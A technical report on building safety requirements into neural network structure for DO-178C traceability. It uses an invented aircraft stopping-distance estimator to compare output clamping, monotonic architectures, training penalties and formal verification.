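# Building Safety Requirements into the Structure of a Neural Network

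## What traceability asks for and why trained weights do not provide it

Requirements traceability means recording, for each software requirement, which part of the design addresses it, which code implements it and which test checks it. Engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and other safety-critical machines must keep these records so that a reviewer can confirm that the product implements every requirement and does nothing else. This is difficult for neural networks because their behaviour comes mostly from weights, which are numbers set automatically during training, and nobody can identify which weights implement a given requirement. For some requirements, engineers can avoid this problem by designing the network, or a few lines of ordinary code around it, so that it cannot violate the requirement whatever the weights are.

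DO-178C sets the rules for software in aviation. The US body RTCA published the standard in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues it as ED-12C. A safety assessment first assigns each piece of software a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developers must meet.

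### Trace links and the two kinds of requirement

A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and the design element, code or test that addresses it. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the typical link as a comment that an engineer types by hand above a function, containing only the requirement's identifier. The comment does not prove that the requirement justifies the code. In their account, it is a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, and its main merit is that the engineer had to think about the justification before typing it.

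A missing link can reveal a mistake. If a requirement has no code attached, somebody probably forgot to implement it. If a piece of code has no requirement attached, it may be superfluous, or it may do something nobody wanted. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, such extra code adds complexity and therefore more places for things to go wrong. To be useful, then, the links have to run in both directions. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US regulator's own engineers, reviewers had always checked both directions in practice, but DO-178C made the duty explicit. DO-178C also made "trace data" a separate item that developers must produce, and extended the chain to test cases, test procedures and test results.

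In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, the argument gives three grounds for concluding that the software's requirements properly refine those of the wider system: traceability, compliance with the system requirements, and accuracy and consistency. They found no explanation in the standard or its supporting document of why the three together are enough. Tracing helps catch omissions, but a complete set of links does not prove that the software is correct.

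DO-178C distinguishes two levels of software requirement. A high-level requirement, written before the software's design is fixed, states what the software must do. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, who heads Verocel, describes such requirements as expressing the software's intended behaviour at its boundaries with the system. The standard defines a low-level requirement as one "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information".

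Take an invented cockpit function. The high-level requirement might read:

> HLR-12: The software shall warn the crew when the aircraft cannot stop on the remaining runway.

No programmer can code that as it stands. Somebody first has to decide that one component will estimate the stopping distance and another will compare the estimate with the runway left. This is a decision about architecture, and only after it can anyone write a low-level requirement for the second component:

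> LLR-12.1: Return TRUE if the estimated stopping distance is greater than the remaining runway length; otherwise return FALSE.

The code follows almost word for word, with its trace link on top:

```
/* [LLR-12.1] */
bool overrun_warning(float stop_dist_m, float runway_left_m) {
    return stop_dist_m > runway_left_m;
}
```

A reviewer can go from HLR-12 to LLR-12.1 to the function and back in under a minute. The other component, which calculates the stopping distance, is harder. If engineers write it as a physics formula, they can trace it the same way. But they might use a neural network instead.

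### What people write and what training produces

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with one further number (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. Engineers often use "weights" to mean both weights and biases, as the rest of this report does. The function f is the activation function, and a common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this in the layers, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum.

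Training sets the weights. Engineers supply a dataset of example inputs with the correct answers, and a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong the network's answer is on an example. The training algorithm then adjusts all the weights by small amounts in whatever direction reduces the loss, and repeats this many times over. Afterwards the engineers freeze the weights and install the network, which from then on only calculates. Practitioners call this second phase inference. (Some systems go on learning in service, which raises further difficulties.)

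| Element | Where it comes from | In the installed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | People collect and label it | No |
| Architecture: layers, connections, activation functions | People design it | Yes |
| Loss function and training settings | People choose them | No |
| Weights | The training algorithm computes them | Yes |

The most important difference is between the second row and the last. Aravantinos and Diehl observe that training changes only values in memory, not the program code. The code that people wrote is short enough for a reviewer to read in full, but it consists of instructions to multiply, add and apply f. The same code would compute an entirely different function with different weights, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing about the stopping distance from reading it.

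Even a tiny network with four inputs, two layers of 32 units and a single output has 1,249 weights. Nearly all of them take part in every answer, so a reviewer could not label any group of them "wet runways". Training again from a different random starting point will generally produce different weights, perhaps just as accurate, and any link to a particular weight would then be void. Software tools do not help much either. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) recounts how, from 2002, researchers began recovering lost links between documents and code with techniques from text search, but a file of weights has no text to search.

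Aviation's usual check for unintended functionality also fails for neural networks. Developers normally run the tests they derived from the requirements and look for code that no test reached, since it may serve no requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach all the code in a network. Coverage of 100% therefore reveals nothing about unintended behaviour.

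### Why the refinement breaks down

Aravantinos and Diehl's central argument is that engineers usually cannot refine a requirement such as "estimate the stopping distance" into pieces small enough to trace. If they could break the function down into an architecture and a set of low-level requirements, they could program the pieces by hand and would not need a network. They turn to networks when attempts at such a breakdown have failed, so the difficulty has little to do with networks themselves. In computer vision, Aravantinos and Diehl's example, networks did better after decades of hand-engineered methods by finding their own decompositions. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, make the same connection, noting that developers very often apply machine learning to problems that are difficult to specify, such as detecting pedestrians.

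The argument works well for vision but is weaker elsewhere. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace in which a compact network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computation. People had already written the function by hand, so a breakdown of it into steps clearly existed. That breakdown still would not provide the missing traceability links, because the old algorithm's low-level requirements describe steps that the network does not follow.

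*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirement. The network largely meets the definition because it is a list of arithmetic operations, and a programmer can write code from that list with little more than a specification of the mathematical library. The code can therefore be traced to the weights, but the weights cannot be traced to the high-level requirement, because people cannot in practice match the values to the functions they implement. The paper concludes that a machine-learning model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. It therefore stays at Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply as they do at Levels A to C.

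A neural network with frozen weights performs the same arithmetic every time, so the gap does not come from non-determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) mistakenly says it does, arguing that traceability requires the same input to always give the same output and that neural networks violate this. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and attribute the difficulty to logic that comes from correlations in data instead of from requirements that people wrote. If randomness were the obstacle, no fixed property of a network's output could be certain, and the remedy described below could not work.

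Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing to the training dataset, the network architecture and the learning configuration (the loss, training settings, random seed, and software and hardware versions). These are enough to generate the network, so they take the place of the missing low-level requirements and software architecture, which together are supposed to contain everything a programmer needs to write the code.

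Tracing the dataset to the requirements takes an intermediate document. A requirement to recognise obstacles "in urban context" applies equally to every picture in an urban dataset, so linking them all to it would not explain why any particular picture was included. In the proposed approach, engineers first divide the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and then trace each picture to its part. If too many pictures fall under one part, the division is too coarse to be useful.

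Engineers usually choose an architecture and learning configuration because they tried it and it worked better than their last attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording this reason by linking each version of the network to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score on a fixed measure of quality. They concede that a developer could cheat by submitting the final version as though it had been the first.

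These records are worth having because they show an investigator which data went into which network, and they reveal gaps in the dataset before those gaps affect the network's behaviour. They are also links to the weights' history. Reviewers for the SAFECOMP safety conference rejected the paper in 2019. In the published reviews, one reviewer objects that the scheme for linking requirements to data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection is correct, and it also applies to the trial-and-error records, because a network whose score rises steadily may still give an absurd answer for some input that nobody tried.

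The industry's own committee has reached much the same conclusion. Since 2019 a joint group of EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering standards body, has been preparing a standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists as a draft. In its slides for a meeting with the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee contrasts machine learning with conventional development, in which people design software for other people to read and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, people cannot directly understand the model's complex design, and the low-level design that the machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

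### Properties that hold whatever the weights are

All of this concerns what the weights do, not the parts of the system that people still write, namely the architecture and any ordinary code around the network. Aravantinos and Diehl note that methods combining deep learning with expert knowledge give engineers more control over the result. They list how to trace the elements these methods add as an open question.

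The opening exists because a requirement that resists refinement as a whole may contain pieces that are perfectly precise. Nobody can write down, step by step, how a network should estimate a stopping distance. Anybody can write down that the estimate must lie between a stated minimum and maximum, and two lines are enough to enforce it:

```
raw      = network(inputs)                   # depends on the trained weights
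estimate = min(max(raw, D_MIN), D_MAX)       # [HLR-14] stay within D_MIN..D_MAX
```

The second line replaces the raw value with the minimum if it is too low and with the maximum if it is too high. A reviewer can identify that line as the code that implements HLR-14, and can follow the comment back to the requirement to see why the line is there. The resulting bound is a guarantee by construction, meaning a property that holds for every value the trained weights can take, because of the network's structure or fixed code. The committee's members had a similar idea in 2021, when Gabreau and colleagues listed "bounding" among the architectural measures that a safety process should define.

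Computer arithmetic sometimes produces a "not a number" result, which comparisons like those in these two lines can let through, so real code has to catch it separately. The guarantee also covers only what the requirement states. A network that returned the minimum distance on every landing would satisfy HLR-14 but be extremely dangerous, and only good data and testing can guard against that.

Within those limits, the link is as solid as the one to the runway comparison above, and it survives retraining: engineers can replace every weight in the network, and a reviewer can still point to the same line. Post-training verification proves a property of one particular trained network, so engineers who rely on it need a new proof whenever the weights change.

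## Choosing which requirements to build into the network

A limit on the output is about the easiest requirement to guarantee by construction. Other requirements take more thought, and some cannot be guaranteed by any structure, so engineers have to sort their requirements before they design the network.

As an invented example, suppose the stopping-distance component's network takes five inputs: three redundant readings of the speed at touchdown (s₁, s₂ and s₃, in metres per second), the aircraft's mass m, and the runway's friction coefficient μ, which is high when the tyres grip well. It outputs the estimated stopping distance in metres. The network has two layers of 32 units, with 1,281 weights in total, and must meet five requirements. In the formulas, x is one complete set of inputs, f(x) is the estimate, v is the median of the three speed readings, g is the acceleration due to gravity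 (9.81 m/s²), and y is the actual stopping distance.

| | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The estimate never falls as speed or mass rises, and never rises as friction rises | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ has speed readings and mass no lower than x, and friction no higher |
| R2 | The estimate lies between 300 and 4,000 m | 300 ≤ f(x) ≤ 4,000 |
| R3 | The order of the three speed readings makes no difference | f(s₁, s₂, s₃, m, μ) = f(s₂, s₁, s₃, m, μ), and likewise for every other order |
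| R4 | The estimate is never below v²/(2μg) | f(x) ≥ v²/(2μg) |
| R5 | 95% of test landings are within 10% of the true distance | \|f(x) − y\| ≤ 0.1y for 95% of test landings |

A function that satisfies R1 is monotonic, which means its output never decreases (or never increases) as a given input increases and the other inputs stay fixed. A function that satisfies R3 is invariant to reordering, so its output stays the same when the readings are reordered.

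### A test for sorting requirements

A requirement is a candidate for building into the network if engineers can state it as a formula over the network's actual inputs and outputs, without reference to the true answer, because a layer or a line of fixed code can only use numbers that exist while the software is running. R1 to R4 all meet this condition. Even R4, which looks like a physical requirement, uses only speed and friction, so a single line of code can compute its floor. For a touchdown at 70 m/s, that floor is about 620 m when μ is 0.4 and about 2,500 m when μ is 0.1.

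R5 cannot be built into the network because it depends on y, which is not known until the aircraft has stopped and an estimate is no longer needed. It also describes a batch of landings, so no single output can satisfy or violate it. Engineers have to use statistics from test landings as evidence that the network meets R5.

"Detect every pedestrian" can't be written as a formula either, though the reason is less obvious. The image is an input, but somebody would have to specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. Aravantinos and Diehl also point out that nobody can expect a network to pass 100% of its tests on functions like this, as ordinary software should. Narrower requirements for the same detector can be written as formulas, for instance that every box it draws around a pedestrian lies inside the image.

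Ducoffe (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a set of slides from Airbus. The company's physical model of braking is too heavy to run on board, so engineers want to replace it with a small network that never gives a shorter distance than the model would. That property refers to the model's answer, so it fails the sorting test. One of Ducoffe's solutions is statistical. It adds a fixed margin to every estimate, then uses 181,000 calibration samples to bound the probability of an underestimate. In the reported case, the bound is 4 in 10,000. The slides also list monotonicity as a safety property, and it concerns only the network.

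A property that passes can sometimes help to prove one that fails. Divide the permitted inputs into small boxes, and in each box find the easiest landing (slowest, lightest, best friction) and the hardest. Suppose engineers check that the network's estimate for the easiest landing is at least the reference model's answer for the hardest. If both the network and the model are monotonic, then for any landing in the box:

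network(landing) ≥ network(easiest) ≥ model(hardest) ≥ model(landing)

A finite number of checks therefore covers infinitely many landings. Ducoffe reports that a method of this kind was much less accurate than an ordinary network without the guarantee, with a root-mean-square error of about 446 compared with 3.3.

Engineers also have to compare the formula with the network's actual inputs, which may not match the wording of the requirement. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) examines a network from an aeronautical research project that estimates braking distance. The requirement was that the distance should increase when the state of the brakes deteriorates. Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), contains the full study. It explains that each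 of the four brakes can be in one of five modes, which experts ranked from best to worst as normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. But the network receives only the number of brakes in each mode and the difference between the left and right sides. When one brake goes from normal to altered, one count falls and another rises, so the requirement is not equivalent to monotonicity in any single input.

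Engineers could fix this by changing the network's inputs to the number of brakes on each side that are in the altered mode or worse, the number in the emergency mode or worse, and so on. A deteriorating brake would then never lower any of these numbers, so the requirement would take the same form as R1.

Requirements that pass the test can need different kinds of structure. R2 and R4 each concern a single run of the network, so a line of code after the network can enforce them. R1 and R3 compare two runs, and code that receives only the current estimate cannot compute what the network would have returned for a heavier aircraft. These guarantees have to come from how the network handles its inputs.

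### Penalty, proof or structure

Engineers can build a requirement into the network's structure, penalise violations during training, or train the network without constraints and then try to prove that it meets the requirement.

A penalty is an extra term in the loss function. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use one for monotonicity. At each training step they pick 1,024 random points from the permitted inputs and measure how steeply the output rises or falls with each monotonic input. Slopes with the wrong sign add to the loss:

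total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average of the squared wrong-way slopes)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a violation relative to an inaccurate answer. The method takes little computation and works with any architecture, but it doesn't prove that the network has the required property. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) that developers usually apply such penalties to samples from the dataset, so the property may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

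Violations can also be hard to spot. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, with a penalty to encourage the predicted risk to rise with four of the 13 inputs. For one person's record, they plotted the output against each of the four inputs with the others held fixed, and all four plots looked right. But the network gave a higher risk to another record that was no higher on any of the four inputs and identical on the rest. The violation did not appear in the plots because each varied only one input.

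Post-training verification can rule out such cases. In a network with one layer of hidden units and the common activation function that zeroes negative numbers, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the slope of the output with respect to one input is

slope = a₁w₁z₁ + a₂w₂z₂ + … + aₙwₙzₙ

where wᵢ is the weight from that input to unit i, aᵢ is the weight from unit i to the output, and zᵢ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Liu and colleagues give this sum to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver finds the smallest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If it is zero or more, the network is monotonic over the whole range. If it is negative, they multiply λ by ten, train again and repeat the check.

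With 100 hidden units, the check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. They report that an exact answer becomes impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables. A solver that stops early may still have shown that the slope cannot be negative. For deeper networks, they split the layers into pairs and verify each pair separately. This test is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotonic even when one of its parts is not, so they also train every pair to be monotonic.

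Vidot shows what verification can reveal about a network that someone else has trained. The braking-distance network had 15 inputs and two layers, of 30 and 29 units. The solver received two copies of it and searched for two situations, identical except for the brakes, in which the network predicted a shorter distance for the worse brakes. Vidot divided the input space into pieces, classified each by whether the property held throughout, failed throughout or held only in part, and then split the pieces where it held only in part. After the first round, the share of the space that violated the property was between 0.03% and 11.57%, and by the fifth that range had narrowed to between 1.39% and 1.61%. The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop.

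The network violated the requirement, and the engineers now knew where. Vidot considers it drastic to insist on the property everywhere, because this may harm accuracy and the aircraft can still be safe if a conventional function takes over in the bad regions. That is a reasonable defence of verification, but the switching logic then becomes safety-critical software with its own requirements, and the bad regions have to be mapped again after retraining. The 1.5% is also a share of possible inputs rather than of landings, so a rare combination of brake failures may account for as much of it as a common one.

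Verifiers have improved since these two studies but still have clear limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. The networks listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) range from about 100 to 138 million weights, but the questions about the largest one concern small changes to particular images. The benchmark's proposers cut vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network, down to two or three layers because verification is so difficult.

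One of the 2025 benchmarks, from Collins Aerospace, consists of networks with 60,000 to 262,000 weights that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. Its properties include monotonicity, but only for shifts of 5% to 20% from a chosen point. R1 is much broader because it covers every permitted combination of inputs.

Until 2026, the competition's standard language for writing properties also could not refer to several runs of the same network, which R1 and R3 require. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version removes this limitation, though some tools still used the old version for constructs they did not support. They also warn that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks compute with rounded numbers. Guarantees by construction have the same weakness until engineers check the deployed code.

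A verifier can easily handle the stopping-distance network, which has only five inputs and 64 hidden units. The main reason to build the requirement into the network is therefore that each retraining requires a new proof, and engineers cannot be sure how long it will take. Ducoffe lists three networks for one collision-avoidance task, for which complete verification took about 4, 9 and 198 hours. If the proof fails, engineers have to train again with no assurance that the next network will pass.

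Building a requirement into a network's structure restricts the functions the network can learn. The simplest monotonic design allows no negative weights. Sartor and colleagues explain that, with the common activation function, such a network can learn only convex functions, roughly those that never bend downwards. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, networks without negative weights were right on 67.3% of COMPAS cases, compared with 68.8% for the verified networks. Newer designs, including those of Sartor and colleagues and of *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), can come arbitrarily close to any monotonic function (universal approximation). They may still be harder to train, so a developer should measure any loss of accuracy.

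| | Penalty during training | Post-training verification | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Nothing, though violations usually become rarer | The property, for one trained network | The property, for every value of the weights |
| Over which inputs | None; it acts only at the sampled points | Every input in the region given to the verifier | Every input the formula covers |
| Computing cost | A little more work at each training step | Seconds to more than a week in the cases above, or no answer at all | Almost none, but possibly some accuracy |
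| After retraining | Measure the violations again | Repeat the proof, and retrain if it fails | Confirm that the structure and fixed code are unchanged |

There is little reason not to build R2 and R4 into the network, since a line or two of code is enough. R3 is nearly as easy to build in. The choice is less clear for R1, and a team that rarely retrains a small network might reasonably prefer to verify it instead. The approaches can also be combined. Liu and colleagues train with a penalty and then prove that the network meets the requirement, and a verifier can independently check a network designed to be monotonic.

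### Checking that the requirement is right

A network that returned 1,500 m for every landing would satisfy R1, R2 and R3. Its estimate never changes, so it never falls when the speed rises. It would violate R4 on slippery runways, where the floor is higher, but a network that always returned 4,000 m would satisfy R4 too wherever the floor is below that figure. Only R5 excludes such networks. R1 to R4 do not guarantee accuracy, and verifying them would not expose the problem, because the proof would succeed.

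Engineers must also check whether each property is true of real landings. This is more urgent when a property is built into the network's structure, because no amount of training data can then make the network violate it.

One way to check R1 and R4 is to write out the forces. At any given speed, air drag D and reverse thrust T slow the aircraft. The wheels add friction in proportion to the weight they carry, which is mg − L, where L is the lift that the wings still produce. Dividing the total force by the mass gives the deceleration:

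a = μg + (D + T − μL)/m

More friction always shortens the stop, provided the aircraft's weight exceeds the lift. A heavier aircraft slows more gently and needs more runway, as R1 assumes, if D + T is greater than μL throughout the landing roll. The effect of mass could reverse if the wings still produce a lot of lift and there is little drag or reverse thrust, so the engineers should confirm that D + T stays above μL for their aircraft.

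The distance in R4, v²/(2μg), is the stopping distance only when the deceleration is exactly μg. The condition that justifies R1's claim about mass makes the deceleration greater than μg, so in this simple model the aircraft stops in a shorter distance. (Braking delays and brake limits, which the model leaves out, would lengthen the stop.) R4 is therefore better understood as a cautious policy of ignoring drag and reverse thrust than as a law of physics. That may be a good policy, but it can conflict with R5. If an aircraft actually stops in less than about 91% of the R4 distance, any estimate that obeys R4 will be more than 10% too high. If this happens on more than 5% of test landings, no network can satisfy both requirements.

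R4 can also contradict R2. At 70 m/s with μ at 0.05, R4's floor is about 5,000 m, which is above R2's maximum. Engineers have to exclude such landings from the permitted inputs or decide which requirement takes priority. The case for building in R3 depends on the three speed sensors being interchangeable. If one is more accurate than the others, its place in the list is useful information that R3 discards.

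Engineers can also check R1 against the dataset by searching for pairs of landings that contradict it, such as a pair in which the lighter, slower aircraft took longer to stop on a better surface. If they find a consistent pattern of contradictions, they have to decide whether to believe the data or the requirement.

A well-known medical case shows why this can be difficult. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. Caruana (2017) recounts that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This pattern was real because people with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment lowered their risk of death. Neural networks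 were the most accurate method in the study, but the researchers judged them unsafe for patients and chose a simpler statistical model.

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a later, more transparent model revealed the same reversal for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers believe the old neural network had also learned it, without anyone noticing. The abstract adds that whether such a pattern is right or wrong depends on how it is used. The records show who died after treatment, so an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care could reasonably rely on them. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk before treatment, so in that case medical knowledge should override the pattern.

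If the hospital's engineers had built in the rule that asthma never lowers the predicted risk, they would have removed the dangerous error. But because the data linked asthma to lower risk, training would probably have settled on asthma having no effect. The network might also have relearned the old pattern through a related input, such as a record of asthma medication. The developers would still have needed better data to learn how much asthma raises the risk.

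Something similar could easily happen with landings. Pilots often brake gently on a dry runway and roll on to a distant exit, but brake as hard as they can on a slippery one. A dataset of ordinary landings might therefore show longer stops on better surfaces. If the network is supposed to estimate the distance under maximum braking, R1 is right and the dataset contains a different quantity. The engineers should keep the requirement, and either collect landings with maximum braking or add braking effort as an input. But if the contradiction persists in controlled tests with the same braking and accurate instruments, the requirement is wrong and they should withdraw it. In either case, they should record the reason beside the requirement, because the next team to retrain the network will find the same pattern in the data.

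## Making the output rise or fall with an input

Once the engineers are satisfied that R1 is true of real landings, they need a network that cannot violate it. The oldest method is to allow no negative weights. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces this method to 1993.

### Why non-negative weights work

Suppose a unit has no negative weights and an activation function that never decreases as its input rises, such as the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If some of the unit's inputs rise and none fall, its weighted sum cannot fall, so its output cannot fall either.

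The same reasoning applies to each later layer, whose inputs are the outputs of the layer before it. The reasoning allows any number of inputs to rise together, as R1 does. It puts no condition on the biases, which stay the same when the inputs change.

A network with two hidden units is enough to see this. Let v be the speed and m the mass, both scaled so that 1 is a typical value:

h₁ = ReLU(v + 2m − 1)

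h₂ = ReLU(3v − 2)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

| | v = 1, m = 1 | v = 1.2, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 2.2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1.6 |
| y = 2h₁ + h₂ | 5 | 6 |
| y = 2h₁ − h₂ | 3 | 2.8 |

The last row changes one weight from 1 to −1, so the estimate y now falls as the aircraft's speed increases above v = 2/3. Below that speed, h₂ is zero and y still rises with speed, so tests on slow landings alone would not reveal the fault.

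Ordinary training would soon make some weights negative. Engineers therefore train an unrestricted number u and use |u| or u² as the weight, so the weight is never negative. This is called reparameterization. *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2024) uses eᵘ instead.

The choice of function can determine whether training converges at all, according to *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019). One reason is that the slope of u² is 2u, so a weight close to zero hardly moves during training. With eᵘ, a weight can never be exactly zero, so an irrelevant input always keeps a little influence.

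Friction has to work the other way round, because the estimate must not rise when μ does. The simplest solution is to give the network −μ, which rises when friction falls. The whole network then takes four lines, in which "@" computes all of a layer's weighted sums:

```
x  = [s1, s2, s3, m, -mu]         # [R1] friction enters with its sign reversed
h1 = relu(abs(U1) @ x  + b1)      # [R1] no negative weights
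h2 = relu(abs(U2) @ h1 + b2)      # [R1] no negative weights
y  = abs(U3) @ h2 + b3            # [R1] no negative weights
```

Without the minus sign in the first line, the network's output would be guaranteed to move in the wrong direction as friction changes.

Runje and Shankaranarayana instead set each input's direction in the first layer. They label an input +1 if the output must rise with it, −1 if the output must fall, and 0 if it is unconstrained, then force the signs of that input's weights to match. Every later layer uses non-negative weights. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses this method in a physics model where internal energy has to rise with entropy and fall with volume. Reversing the input is slightly easier for a reviewer to check. After training, the engineers can compute the absolute values of the weights once and install those, so the reviewer only has to search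 the file for negative weights.

### The convexity limit

A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, as Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) prove in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Adding convex functions together with non-negative weights gives another convex function. ReLU takes the larger of its input and zero, which also keeps a convex function convex. Every unit is therefore a convex function of the network's inputs, however many units or layers the network has.

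Their example of a function that these networks can't approximate closely is √x for x between 0 and 1, where every such network is wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere. To see why, suppose the error is never more than e. The output is then at most e at x = 0 and at most 1 + e at x = 1. Because the network is convex, its output at x = 1/4 is at most 1/4 + e. But √(1/4) is 1/2, so the output there is also at least 1/2 − e. Both can hold only if e is at least 1/8.

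Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same limit with x³, which bends downwards between −1 and 0 and upwards between 0 and 1. Increasing the number of hidden units from 2 to 32 hardly improved the fit of a network without negative weights.

For stopping distances, the limit to convex functions may reduce accuracy very little. The distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, which is convex, and it also curves upwards as friction falls, but it is not convex in mass. The simple force model used to check R1 shows this for a touchdown at 70 m/s, with μ at 0.4 and D + T exceeding μL by a constant 12,000 newtons. An aircraft of 40 tonnes stops in about 580 m, one of 60 tonnes in 594 m and one of 80 tonnes in 601 m. The first 20 extra tonnes add 14 m and the next 20 only 7 m, which no convex function can reproduce. Even so, a straight line stays within 2 m of the true curve over this range,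 and R5 allows an error of 10%. This kind of check is worth doing first, because the plain design may be good enough.

### Designs that can bend both ways

If it isn't good enough, the network needs a component whose output can level off. The simplest is a threshold unit, which outputs 0 while its weighted sum is negative and 1 otherwise. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that networks of these units with no negative weights can come arbitrarily close to any continuous monotonic function over a bounded range of inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce the proof. With one input, the network's output is a staircase. Each threshold unit adds one step, and the unit's outgoing weight sets the step's height. These weights are never negative because the function never falls. More steps give a closer fit. Each further input takes another hidden layer, so R1's five inputs would need five hidden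 layers.

Mikulincer and Reichman reduced this to four layers (three hidden layers and the output) for any number of inputs. They also proved that two layers are too few for two or more inputs, but left open whether three are enough. A small example adapted from theirs shows why two are too few. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to output 0 at the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at (1, 1). Some hidden units must switch on between (0, 0) and (1, 1) to raise the output. A unit with weights a and b receives a + b at (1, 1), and either 2a or 2b is at least as large. Each of these units is therefore also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), and raises the output there, where it should be 0.

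These results show only that suitable weights exist. Mikulincer and Reichman's construction takes about 39 million units to approximate a function with a slope of at most 1 and five inputs between 0 and 1 to an accuracy of 0.1. Practical networks usually need far fewer. But the paper also proves that, for some monotonic functions, the number of units a network without negative weights needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while an ordinary network can approximate the same functions with a modest number.

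Training also needs slopes to follow, and a threshold unit is flat everywhere except at its jump. Engineers therefore replace it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is still nearly flat at both ends, so units can get stuck there. Sartor and colleagues add that a network with bounded activations can only represent bounded functions. This is a safety concern because, for a touchdown faster than any in the dataset, the estimated stopping distance could level off when it should keep rising. The estimate would still satisfy R1 because it would not fall.

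*Monotonic Networks* (Sill, 1997) uses maximums and minimums instead of an activation function. The first layer computes weighted sums, with no negative weights on inputs that should raise the output, and divides the sums into groups. The network takes the largest sum in each group, then outputs the smallest of those results. For instance, taking the smaller of 3v and v + 2 gives a function that rises steeply until v = 1 and more gently after that, a downward bend that ReLU cannot produce. Such networks can approximate any continuous, differentiable monotonic function. They are hard to train because only one sum determines the output for a given input, so the gradient is zero for the weights in all the other sums. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) eases this problem by replacing the maximum and minimum with smooth versions that increase whenever any of their inputs increases.

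Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the ordinary layered structure and mix three activation functions within each layer. Some units use ReLU. Others use its reflection, −ReLU(−z), which is concave because it rises to zero and then stays flat. The rest use a bounded function built from the two. All three functions are non-decreasing, so the monotonicity proof still applies. Their approximation proof uses only the bounded units, but in their experiments, networks with mostly the other two kinds were easier to train.

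Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded units are unnecessary. It is enough for the layers to alternate between an activation that goes flat on the left, like ReLU, and one that goes flat on the right, like its reflection. Together they can build a step:

ReLU(−ReLU(0.5 − αx) + 1)

This is 0 when αx is below −0.5, 1 when αx is above 0.5, and a straight ramp in between. Increasing α makes the ramp as steep as necessary. Four layers with no negative weights are again enough.

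More surprisingly, they also show that a network with only *non-positive* weights can do the same using plain ReLU. Each layer reverses the direction of change, so an even number of layers restores it. Two such layers compute −|W₂| ReLU(−|W₁|x + b), which is the same as a non-negative layer with the reflected activation in the middle, so the signs of the weights produce the alternation automatically. In practice, such a network may not start learning if all the inputs are positive and the biases start at zero, because every unit in the first layer then outputs zero and has zero slope.

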